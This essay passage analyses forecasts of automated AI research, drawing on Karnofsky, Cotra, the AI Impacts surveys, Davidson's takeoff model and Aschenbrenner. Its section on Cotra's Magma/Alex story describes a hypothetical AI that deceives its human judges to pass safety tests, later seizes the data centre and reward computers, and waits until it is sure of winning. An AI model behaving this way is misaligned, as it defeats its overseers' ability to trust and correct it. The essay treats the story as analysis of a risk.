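Karnofsky began with a deliberately unrealistic example of an AI that learns to do research the way the program AlphaZero mastered chess and Go. AlphaZero played against itself and adjusted its neural network after each result. The research AI would play a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", with moves such as downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges would score how much progress it made.

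He expected the real process to be more practical. Companies might train separate AIs to write papers, design manufacturing processes or check for errors, and then train "manager" AIs to assign the work. Or AIs might use huge amounts of trial and error to acquire generic human abilities, such as brainstorming and learning from textbooks. They could then learn science about as efficiently as a person does.

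Training specialists doesn't require the inclusion assumption, because developers teach the AI each part of research in turn. The route through generic abilities comes close to an argument for the assumption, because an AI that can learn new subjects the way people do can also learn AI research. This is more informative than a definition because it gives a mechanism people can test.

But the evidence was thin. Karnofsky called it preliminary, and he cited OpenAI's work on improving language models' behaviour, which is far from original science. Learning like a normal human also isn't enough for frontier AI research, which most people couldn't do even after reading the textbooks.

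Karnofsky expected companies to use different AI systems for increasingly broad tasks, each with its own source of revenue, until some set of them could do everything in research that used to require a person. He didn't expect this to come from a single deliberate project. Much ordinary work might become automatable along the way, though he didn't say how much. He thought PASTA was more likely than not this century, partly because AI research was getting cheaper and better funded.

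### The last 1% of research

Karnofsky soon returned to what he considered the series' biggest weakness. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of the work that science requires. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance. The remaining 1% could then hold up scientific progress.

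How much the remaining 1% slows research depends on whether it is 1% of the time or 1% of the tasks. If it is 1% of the *time* a project takes, and AI makes the rest instantaneous, research becomes a hundred times faster, which is still an explosion by any normal standard. If it is 1% of the *tasks*, the speedup could be much smaller, because a few tasks can take up much of the time. If a five-year project includes a year of waiting for a regulator, AI that did everything else instantly would make it only five times faster, however little work the waiting involved.

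Karnofsky largely accepted the criticism, conceding that he hadn't spelled out how AI could automate every necessary activity or shown convincingly that progress would avoid bottlenecks. But he replied that extreme automation needn't extend to the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, because these could feed a loop of growing energy, materials and computing power.

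None of those four is AI research, so the reply narrows the milestone and also suggests that explosive growth could happen without self-improving AI research. But this route relies on robots, mines and factories, which are slower to change than software.

For evidence on timing, the series drew on expert forecasts about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but Karnofsky worried that the experts had been picturing something slightly weaker. If so, research could be among the few tasks left out, and the forecasts support his dates for PASTA only with the inclusion assumption.

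### Magma and Alex

Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, used PASTA as the starting point for a takeover story. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), she imagined a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to advance frontier science on its own.

Magma wants Alex to do anything a scientist could do at a desk with a computer, including reading, sending email, using design software, holding calls with collaborators, writing code and training other machine-learning models. For simplicity, Alex takes an image of a computer screen as input and outputs keystrokes.

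Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do on computers. Most of the story concerns the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which Alex attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, or reward. The tasks include olympiad mathematics, games, programming, answering questions and giving business advice. Cotra called the method "human feedback on diverse tasks", or HFDT, because much of the reward comes from human judgments, though some comes from automatic scores.

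All of this happens in what Cotra called the lab phase, when Alex has no direct access to the internet and Magma's engineers can easily shut it down or restore an earlier version. The engineers reward honest and helpful behaviour, look for bad behaviour and train it away. Eventually Alex passes every safety test they can devise.

Cotra thought it would pass for the wrong reason, because human judges make mistakes and a model sometimes scores higher by telling them what they want to hear. In her example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, an honest answer about the solar system would have scored badly. A model that understands its situation can do better by "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible and deceiving its judges when that raises its score.

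Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex, connects them to the internet and sets them to work on research. They soon resemble a civilisation inside the company's data centre, with science more advanced than everyone else's. Cotra compared Magma's staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The staff can no longer judge Alex's individual decisions, so they reward it according to crude signs such as rising profits.

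At some point the copies become powerful enough to take over. If Alex wants reward, it can get the maximum by seizing and defending the computers that record the reward. If it wants something else, it can pursue that more freely without human control. Punishing failed attempts might only teach it to wait until it is sure of winning.

### Where the story assumes research ability

Cotra stated three assumptions at the start, and claimed only that takeover is more likely than not if all three hold.

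- *Racing forward.* AI companies try to build the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before those models could defeat humanity.
- *HFDT scales far.* Training larger models on more and harder tasks eventually produces models that can advance frontier research autonomously, and that go on becoming more powerful. It requires no change in the basic training strategy.
- *Naive safety effort.* Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

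Cotra adopted the assumptions about racing and safety to work out what would happen without better precautions, not because she believed them. She considered "HFDT scales far" plausible enough to examine, but wrote that she wouldn't defend it in the post.

Here the story assumes that AI can do frontier AI research. Cotra listed the fields that Magma particularly wants Alex to advance: chips, biotechnology, materials, energy, robotics and manufacturing, software engineering, and "ML research itself" (ML is machine learning). She introduced Alex's research ability in two ways, by openly granting that it was an assumption and by making AI research one of the things Magma trains Alex to do.

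The story assumes that one broad course of training produces frontier-level ability in every field on the list, rather than inferring that AI can do AI research because it can do most jobs. That assumption could fail for some fields. Alex might excel at materials science and biotechnology but have mediocre judgment about machine-learning experiments. Such a model would still achieve much of what Magma wants, but the story doesn't discuss it.

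Cotra's story also has no earlier period of broad automation. She stipulated that AI hasn't significantly transformed the world before Magma deploys Alex, so research and economic growth are going at roughly the 2022 pace. She did this only to keep the story simple. By the end of the lab phase Alex could presumably do most desk jobs, so the same training run produces both the ability to do other people's work and the ability to do research. Whether Alex could do most paid work depends on how much of that work is physical, but this doesn't affect the plot, because Magma puts the copies of Alex straight into research.

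Skill at AI research also helps to explain why Alex understands its own position. Cotra argued that Magma would want to automate machine-learning research, and that a model that could design training programmes and reward signals for systems like itself would know a great deal about how its own training worked. But Alex could understand its position without frontier research ability. It can read about machine learning, it interacts with people constantly, and its trainers would probably tell it what it is, so it only needs to understand the field about as well as a good student.

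### How the copies multiply

Deployment would increase research labour enormously before any feedback began. Cotra pointed out that training a model usually means running it for a vast amount of subjective time, so the chips that trained Alex could run a great many copies. Suppose a six-month training run gave Alex 500,000 years of experience. If a year of work needs as much computing power as a year of experience in training, the same chips could run a million copies at human speed.

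Cotra also expected each copy to be faster than a person, and gave a rough calculation:

1. The researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip at the time, did about 1.5 × 10^14, so roughly ten chips would match the brain's computing power.
2. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds about 10^14 bytes. An A100 holds about 8 × 10^10, so it takes roughly a thousand chips to match the brain's memory.
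3. A model with as much stored information as a brain therefore needs a thousand chips to hold it. Those chips have about a hundred times the computing power needed to run it at human speed.

This argument is about fast thinking, which wouldn't make a training run or a laboratory experiment finish any sooner. It would speed up research that is mostly reading and coding much more than research that is mostly waiting for results.

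The copies' work could then increase their number or ability in three ways.

| Route | What the copies do | What increases | Does it need AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Design more efficient computer chips | Copies per dollar spent on chips | No, though it needs skill at chip design |
| Profit | Any work that earns money, such as trading, logistics or drug research | Money to buy chips | No |
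| AI research | Improve their own knowledge and efficiency | Copies per chip, and work done by each copy | Yes |

One can combine the three routes in a single expression:

research labour = money spent on chips × computing power per dollar × copies per unit of computing power × work per copy

Profits raise the first quantity, better hardware raises the second, and AI research raises the last two. If all four double, research labour grows sixteenfold, but if Alex can do everything except AI research, only the first two double and the growth is fourfold. The loop still works in that case, because more copies earn more money and design better chips.

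In Bostrom's version of the story, a lucrative machine that couldn't do AI research would have to pay for scarce human researchers. The profit route also avoids this limit, because Magma can spend the money on more copies of Alex. Without AI research, Magma would have more copies but not smarter ones, and the story would need something like Karnofsky's separate argument that human-level AIs could defeat humanity.

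The routes differ greatly in speed. New chips take time to manufacture and install in data centres, and new chip factories take years to build. Cotra wrote that the explosion could take very little time from a human point of view, partly because Magma can apply a software change to every copy of Alex almost instantly, but that reason applies only to the AI research route. Someone who doubts that Alex could do AI research could still expect self-reinforcing growth, but should expect people to have more time to notice it.

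*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) later divided the AI research route further, into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks it already performs. In the paper's model, greater capability alone can't sustain an intelligence explosion, because it spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks without adding automated researchers. The paper identifies efficiency as the limiting factor, although its 95% intervals don't rule out that both conditions fail.

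By assumption, Alex can already do essentially all of the research tasks on the day Magma deploys it. It has almost no capability left to gain in the paper's sense, so further acceleration from software would have to come from efficiency. The assumption that "HFDT scales far" implies that Alex can do the research, but it doesn't establish whether the research would yield efficiency gains quickly enough. Tom Davidson later tried to quantify that kind of question in a growth model.

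### The support Cotra offered

Cotra didn't defend "HFDT scales far" as a whole, but she gave several reasons for taking it seriously.

The best-documented point is that the training methods already existed. Developers had used prediction to train language models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, imitation to prepare AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft, and human feedback to train models to follow instructions. Cotra wrote that a team with a large enough neural network, enough computing power and enough money for human labour could try to train something like Alex right away, without learning to do anything fundamentally new.

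That was a good guess about the training method, since leading companies went on to train models on huge amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. But having a method doesn't show how capable the resulting model will be. Cotra acknowledged that the method might fail because the necessary model might be too expensive, developers might run out of sufficiently hard and varied tasks, or the training might not work well at that scale.

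Cotra's argument that varied training produces general skill bears more directly on the inclusion assumption. A model that only has to predict wedding announcements in the *New York Times* can rely on memorisation, but one that has to predict many kinds of text very accurately can't memorise them all. Training therefore pushes it to learn deeper principles, such as how physical objects behave and what people are likely to want, which it can then apply to new situations. Cotra contrasted language models, which responded fairly sensibly to new instructions, with game-playing systems that arguably relied on memorised tactics.

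This explains why competence in many fields might carry over to another one. But Cotra assumed that Alex was already powerful enough to transform science, and used it only to argue that Alex would then have a broad understanding of the world. The examples also concern responding sensibly, which is a much lower standard than choosing a good research programme. Broad understanding helps with research taste, but plenty of people who have it lack research taste.

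Cotra described programming and machine-learning research as "very lucrative" and inferred that Alex would probably be very proficient at them, since Magma would want to automate them. The potential profit is a good reason to expect companies to train AI systems to do AI research, but companies also have strong commercial reasons to want robots that can do housework.

### A simplified story

Cotra repeatedly warned that the story was unrealistic. She wrote that it was very unlikely to happen exactly as written, and that it wasn't her "mainline picture" of how transformative AI would arrive. She mainly expected slower progress, more division of labour among models, and continuous training over many years, with no clear line between building one model and deploying another. The most advanced systems would have learned much of what they knew from the work of earlier models that were already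 deployed.

Cotra set the story in the late 2020s because she thought transformative AI was more likely to resemble the story's scenario if it arrived early. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, also from 2022, gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. These dates were earlier than her previous ones, partly because she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative.

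Cotra mainly expected a more gradual world, in which Magma would already have used weaker models to automate parts of its research, so progress would be fast before anything like Alex appeared. Some of those models might also help people supervise Alex. She wasn't convinced that this would make the situation much safer, and she thought her conclusions about deception would still apply.

Events since then have looked more like her main expectation than like the story. By August 2026, AI agents were doing a large amount of work in OpenAI's research organisation while people set the priorities. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also described a gradual process. AI first speeds up researchers while depending on their oversight, then handles parts of projects under human direction, and finally runs complete research cycles.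 Alex begins at the last of these stages. Many of these researchers still talked about an intelligence explosion as though it would follow naturally from automating AI research, but they differed greatly on when it would happen and how fast.

### What readers disputed

A commenter on Cotra's post, a machine-learning researcher and PhD student at Cambridge, disputed the assumption she had declined to defend, putting the probability that HFDT would lead to PASTA at approximately zero. The commenter divided research into ten steps, from reading papers to judging the finished result, and said five seemed to need major breakthroughs: forming hypotheses, inventing experiments, judging which experiments are worth doing, choosing a hypothesis based on the results, and judging the paper.

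The commenter expected reinforcement learning with human feedback to produce a research assistant that could write drafts and run constrained experiments, but not one that could complete the whole research process. The method had worked on short tasks with frequent and accurate rewards. A research project can take months, and even experts may find it hard to tell whether an idea was good.

Other readers thought "approximately zero" was far too confident. One pointed out that researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, only five years earlier, and that a similar argument then would have ruled out many things language models had since learned to do. The commenter answered that this reasoning would count against the need for *any* breakthrough. The reader replied that they were only unsure whether a breakthrough was needed. Someone else noted that in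 fields such as mathematics, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so the feedback problem would be less severe there.

The replies are more convincing about probability, because a list of things that current methods do badly doesn't justify near certainty about what larger versions will do. But the commenter identified the right difficulty. The five steps mostly require research taste, which people at OpenAI were still supplying in 2026.

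The commenter also argued from timelines. Cotra thought that if HFDT could produce transformative AI, it might well do so soon. The commenter said most machine-learning researchers didn't expect human-level AI within ten or twenty years, so they must have doubted that existing methods were enough. This inference is reasonable, but no more reliable than the forecasts it relies on.

Some readers accepted Alex's abilities but questioned whether it would take over. One thought the behaviour of a model trained this way was much less predictable than Cotra suggested, and gave only a 10% chance that it would converge on some kind of catastrophe, plus a further 30% chance of unstable behaviour that included catastrophic actions. Another asked why Alex would need to control humanity when controlling Magma's data centre would be enough to control its reward. Cotra's answer, in her post, is that people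 would try to take the data centre back, so Alex would have to be able to stop them.

Some people also found deployment implausible. One commenter thought that large technology companies were too afraid of lawsuits and bad publicity to release millions of open-ended agents. A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* doubted that politicians and voters would let AI take over decisions from human managers.

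These objections are stronger against some feedback routes than others. To earn profits or get new chips made, Magma has to deal with customers, suppliers and regulators. The copies could do much of their AI research on the company's own computers, and many of the researchers interviewed in 2026 expected leading companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. Caution about public release could therefore slow the hardware and profit routes but have little effect on the AI research route.

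## Surveys and growth models that count AI research separately, 2016–2025

Respondents to Bostrom's surveys estimated when machines could carry out most human professions, but their answers didn't show whether they counted AI research among them. Katja Grace, who had run the reading group on his book, later led three larger surveys with colleagues at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, and elsewhere. They surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and they listed "AI researcher" as a separate occupation alongside truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon.

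### Every task and every occupation

For the first survey round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to consider what is feasible, not what companies would adopt, and to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as eligibility for a jury.

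Both milestones are far more demanding than broad automation because they cover every task or occupation rather than most of them. AI that reached either one could, by definition, do AI research, like Good's ultraintelligent machine.

Each respondent gave three combinations of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average curve reached 50%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results of the second and third rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

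| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Only some respondents answered each question. In 2023, for example, the date for every task was based on 1,714 answers and the date for every occupation on 774.

The dates in the last two columns are between 69 and 104 years apart, though they ought to be nearly the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the difference can't come from putting more optimistic people in one group.

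Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about all occupations had first considered four specific jobs and named one they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made them more cautious. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added that some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered about adoption even though the instructions told them not to.

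This framing effect makes it hard to take a single date from these surveys. Someone citing the 2023 round for human-level AI could choose either 2047 or 2116, because the two milestones sound almost identical. The forecasts are also unstable. The date by which AI is expected to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after moving only one year in the previous six.

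### AI researcher comes last of the four jobs

The order of the four named jobs is more reliable than any single date, because the same people answered about all four in the same format. AI Impacts published the median answers from 2016. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for automation to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability within a given number of years.

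| Occupation | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% |

For truck drivers, people asked for a year and people asked for a probability both gave automation a 50% chance within ten years. For AI researchers, the answers differed widely, with one group giving automation within 50 years a 50% chance and the other giving it 10%. Both groups still placed AI researcher last of the four jobs to be automated.

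The averaged curves from the same round show the same order and even later dates. Respondents with first degrees from Europe put the 50% point 80 years away for AI researchers and 46 years away for surgeons. The figures were 124 and 41 years for respondents with first degrees from North America, and 109 and 31 years for those with first degrees from Asia. The Asian group put the 50% point for *all* occupations 104 years away, about five years before their date for AI researchers, which is impossible because AI research is one of the occupations. This suggests that respondents hadn't thought very precisely about dates a century away.

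In 2023, respondents still expected AI researcher to be the last of the four jobs to be automated, though the gap was shrinking. Since 2016, forecasts for AI researchers had moved earlier, while those for the other three jobs had moved later. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Among people who gave years, the average forecast for AI researchers, with the most extreme answers removed, moved about 22 years earlier (95% interval: 9 to 35). The average for surgeons moved six years earlier, and the average for truck drivers hardly changed.

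These respondents expected AI to be able to drive trucks, sell shoes and perform surgery decades before it could replace an AI researcher. If they were right, the inclusion assumption would be false for a long time. The three occupations are quite different, and one is highly skilled, but they are not "most jobs", so the answers don't strictly describe a world with broad automation and no automated AI research.

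AI researchers may have ranked their own job last because it is unusually hard to automate, and they know it best, including the parts that outsiders don't see. But people in most professions probably find their own work harder to replace than other people's. When the 2023 respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by "Life, Physical, and Social Science", with 77.

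The occupation of AI researcher also differs somewhat from frontier AI research. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia, and they may have pictured a professor who teaches, supervises students and applies for grants. AI could do everything that matters at a leading AI company and still be unable to do that professor's job. The question also covers only full automation, so AI that did 95% of an AI researcher's work would not count, although it might greatly speed up progress.

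The 2023 respondents expected AI to do parts of the job sooner. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download an open language model and improve its score on a chosen benchmark without help. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported that respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to replicate a machine-learning study within 12 years, and to carry out a new study and write it up well enough for a leading conference within 19 years.

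For that last task, AI would get a one-sentence description of the research question, so it wouldn't need the research taste to choose one. This fits the idea that choosing what to work on will be the last part of the job to be automated. But the framing effect could also explain it again, because the paper is a task and "AI researcher" is an occupation.

### Opinions on an intelligence explosion

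The surveys also tested the speed-up assumption by asking respondents to rate an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct, the median respondent chose "about even chance" in all three rounds. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 24% chose an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

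The argument starts with AI that already does nearly all research, so people could accept it and still think such AI was a century away. Their opinions about the argument are therefore evidence about whether such AI would speed up progress, not about whether broad automation would include AI research.

Other respondents answered questions that assumed machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates in 2023 were a 20% chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically (by a factor of ten, for example) within two years, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The median estimates that machines would be *vastly* better than people at all professions were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. The machines assumed in the questions could do AI research by definition, so the low two-year figures mainly reflect doubt that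 these changes would follow so quickly. Most takeover scenarios depend on a transition much faster than thirty years.

One question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) bears on why the speed-up might be limited. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much researcher effort, and the median answer was 25% less. When they instead imagined that the cost of computing hardware had fallen fivefold rather than twentyfold, the median answer was 60% less.

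A rough calculation turns the first answer into a forecast. If halving the labour leaves 75% of the progress, and the same relationship holds at every scale, progress is proportional to labour raised to the power of about 0.4:

progress = labour^0.415, because 0.5^0.415 = 0.75

Ten times as much research labour would then make progress 2.6 times faster, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 257 times as much labour. AI could perhaps supply that much, since copies cost little compared with people. But the calculation extrapolates very far from an opinion about halving human effort, and it ignores any improvement in the quality of researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues also saw suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100% to these questions in 2023, which suggested that some people had misunderstood them.

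### Davidson's takeoff model

A survey can record which job people expect AI to automate last, but it can't show what would follow from that order. Tom Davidson's report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) models those consequences. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky and Cotra also worked, and *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* later cited it. One reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

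"Compute-centric" means that AI's abilities rise smoothly with the computing power used in training and with the efficiency of the algorithms. Multiplying the two gives *effective compute*. A company that uses ten times as much computing power and algorithms that are ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute. The feedback works as follows:

1. More effective compute lets AI do more of the tasks that people do.
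2. Some of those tasks produce goods and services. Automating them makes the economy larger, which leaves more money for chips and training.
3. Other tasks are part of research on algorithms and chips. Automating them speeds up that research.
4. More money, better chips and better algorithms all increase effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do 100%. These percentages weight jobs by their economic value, so they are closer to a share of wages than a share of jobs. Scott Alexander's summary of the report, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, gives the central forecast as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

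Takeoff speed depends heavily on the *effective FLOP gap*, which is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do the first 20%. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) A small gap means a fast takeoff because developers cross it quickly. There was little evidence about its size. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Davidson judged that existing AI wasn't close to doing 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap therefore had to start above that amount of compute, which limits its size but still allows a wide range.

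The model separates research tasks from tasks in goods and services, and one parameter sets how much more training one group needs than the other. This makes the inclusion assumption a matter of degree. If research needs less training than other work, AI automates it first and the scenario doesn't need the assumption. If research needs slightly more, the assumption is false for a while and then becomes true. If it needs a million times more, broad automation could last for many years without automated AI research.

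Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the parameters and see the result. The model can't show which order is right, because the user sets the order.

### Automating research earlier or later

A much simpler model shows why the order matters. The numbers here are for illustration and are not Davidson's:

- AI can do 20% of tasks in goods and services today. It needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all of them, and 10,000 times as much again to become superintelligent.
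- Effective compute grows tenfold a year. Half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from more and better chips, and half from better algorithms.
- Once AI can do all the research on algorithms, algorithms improve ten times faster. The growth from chips stays the same.

Each stage requires effective compute to grow 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude. Before AI automates research, it grows by one order of magnitude a year, half from chips and half from algorithms. Afterwards it grows by 5.5 orders of magnitude a year, because algorithms contribute 5 while chips still contribute 0.5.

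In the *earlier* case, AI can do the research after two years, when effective compute has increased 100-fold, halfway through the first stage. The remaining 100-fold increase takes 2/5.5 years, or about four months.

In the *later* case, AI can't do the research until effective compute has grown 100,000-fold, a year after AI becomes able to do all the work in goods and services. Effective compute then grows by 5.5 orders of magnitude a year, so the last three before superintelligence take about six and a half months.

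| When AI can do the research | From 20% to 100% of goods and services | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2 years 4 months | 9 months |
| At the same time as the last other task | 4 years | 9 months |
| Later | 4 years | 1 year 7 months |

Automating research earlier shortens the first stage, when AI visibly becomes able to do more ordinary jobs. A government that began preparing when AI could do 20% of the work would have about three years before superintelligence, compared with more than five and a half in the later case. It would also get less warning from the job market, because most of the remaining jobs would become automatable within a few months.

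The later case includes a year in which AI could do every job except AI research. If AI never learned to do that research, the second stage would take four years and produce a system far better than people at everything except improving itself. Progress would continue because human researchers and chip makers would still be working.

These results depend on the assumed tenfold speed-up, and the order of automation matters much less if the speed-up is much smaller. If automated research only doubles the rate of progress in algorithms, effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year after automation. The first stage then takes three years and four months in the earlier case, eight months less than if AI automated research at the end of the stage.

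The example also assumes that AI research becomes fully automated all at once. In Davidson's model, AI takes over tasks gradually, so progress would begin to accelerate before AI could do the last research task. This would shorten the total time in every row.

### Feedback from the wider economy

The example keeps the growth from chips constant, which is probably least realistic in the later case. AI that could do every job except research would be worth an enormous amount of money, and its owners would spend some of it on chips. If that doubled the growth from chips, the one-year wait for automated research would shrink to eight months.

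Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous", is a model built around this kind of feedback. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates how much people invest instead of taking the amount as given. As AI automates more work, the economy produces more, which changes how much is worth investing in chips and better AI, and those investments allow further automation. Like Davidson's model, GATE links AI's abilities to computing power.

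This loop, like the profit route in Cotra's story, can run without the inclusion assumption, so GATE is useful for studying how far broad automation could go by paying for its own expansion. Like Davidson's model, it can show what follows from a set of assumptions but not whether AI will be able to do a particular job.

GATE also includes *adjustment costs*, the extra expense of expanding quickly, which slow the loop down. For example, a company that wants ten times as many chips next year has to outbid other buyers and pay more to have power stations built quickly.

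## Situational Awareness, 2024

Growth models such as Davidson's let users decide whether AI automates AI research before or after other work. Leopold Aschenbrenner made that choice himself in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2027, and that AGI would lead to superintelligence by taking over AI research, which he considered easier to automate than many other jobs.

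### From trend lines to experts

Aschenbrenner's forecast, in *Situational Awareness*' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, counts progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each of which is a factor of ten. He identified three sources of progress:

- *Computing power.* The amount that companies used to train leading models had grown by about half an OOM a year, or roughly threefold.
- *Algorithmic efficiency.* Better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate.
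- *"Unhobbling".* This was his word for removing obvious limitations from a model, for example by letting it reason step by step, use tools or work for longer. He didn't put these gains on the same scale.

The first two together add about one OOM of effective compute a year. The end of 2027 is almost five years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the trends imply about five OOMs, or a factor of 100,000. That was his best guess, within a range of three to six OOMs.

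He then estimated what these OOMs would mean for models' abilities. A similar increase had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size would probably produce models that outperform the best experts in a field. Unhobbling would turn them from chatbots into something like remote colleagues, who could read a company's documents and then work alone for weeks.

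The trend lines in *Situational Awareness* have held up well. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review for which Harris had the AI model Claude do the analysis, found investment and algorithmic efficiency ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions. But those are inputs to AI progress, and Aschenbrenner's evidence about abilities came mostly from exams and benchmarks, such as a set of high-school competition problems on which the best score rose from about 5% to over 90% in three years. None of those exams tested AI research, so he needed a separate argument that a model with expert-level scores could do a researcher's job.

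Aschenbrenner admitted that his error bars were large and that progress could stall if companies ran out of training data. In *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was less confident that the trend lines would stay straight or mean what Aschenbrenner thought they meant. He also pointed out that most of the series, including its advice on national security, depends on these claims about capability.

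### Two definitions of AGI

The first essay defined AGI twice within a few paragraphs. Aschenbrenner first wrote that AGI systems would automate "basically all cognitive jobs", meaning every job that people could do remotely. He then complained that others were watering the term down, and said he meant a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer".

The definition based on remote jobs resembles broad automation, but it leaves out physical work and doesn't specify whether to measure automation by jobs or by wages. AI research is a remote job, so the definition includes it unless it is one of the exceptions that the word "basically" allows.

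The definition based on AI research covers no other occupation, so an AI that could do all of OpenAI's research but couldn't run a marketing department would meet it and fail the other definition of AGI. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires only an AI that meets the research definition. Aschenbrenner therefore didn't have to infer research ability from success in other jobs, but he still had to show that companies could build an AI with that ability.

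### Could AI do the job?

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." In response to the common objection that AI will struggle with robotics or laboratory biology, he accepted that both might take longer but argued that an intelligence explosion needs neither.

*Situational Awareness* argues that AI doesn't need a body to replace AI researchers at leading companies, because they can do their whole job on a computer. This removes one obstacle, but it doesn't show that AI has the necessary ability, since work done entirely on a computer can still be very difficult, such as writing a prize-winning novel.

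Aschenbrenner also called an AI researcher's job "fairly straightforward, in the grand scheme of things". In his description, researchers read papers, think of questions, run experiments to answer them, interpret the results and repeat. This is accurate, but it would fit almost any experimental science, including biology, which he expected to be harder to automate. Two of the steps are hard even though they are easy to describe, because thinking of a good question and interpreting an ambiguous result require research taste.

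Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that these tasks require common sense and abstract reasoning, which language models lacked. The article cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. This objection is weaker now, because ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since reported a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder version. The article also makes a better objection, that experts never write down much of what they know, so models can't learn it from published text. An AI working inside a company could learn some of it from internal records, including records of failed experiments.

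Aschenbrenner's examples make AI research sound harder than he claimed. An intern at a leading AI company told him they had spent months proposing experiments, only for a senior researcher to reply that the results were already predictable. The intern could presumably read the papers and run the experiments, but didn't yet have the senior researcher's judgment. Aschenbrenner also asked readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an exceptionally productive researcher at OpenAI. Radford would hardly be so valuable if the work were straightforward. These examples support the claim that excellent AI researchers would speed up progress, but they also imply that an AI would have to meet a higher standard.

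He did suggest that an AI might acquire that judgment by being trained to predict the outcomes of millions of machine-learning experiments. Companies can test this idea by running experiments and comparing the results with the model's predictions.

### Simple to state, hard to find

Aschenbrenner's most concrete evidence was that some of the biggest breakthroughs in machine learning were simple and "hacky". He gave these examples:

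- *Normalization* keeps the numbers inside a neural network within a stable range.
- *Residual connections* change a layer's output from f(x) to f(x) + x, so the layer only has to learn a correction to its input.
- *The Chinchilla scaling laws* corrected an earlier rule about how large a model to train on a given amount of data. Aschenbrenner described the correction as fixing a bug, and estimated that it made training at least three times as efficient.

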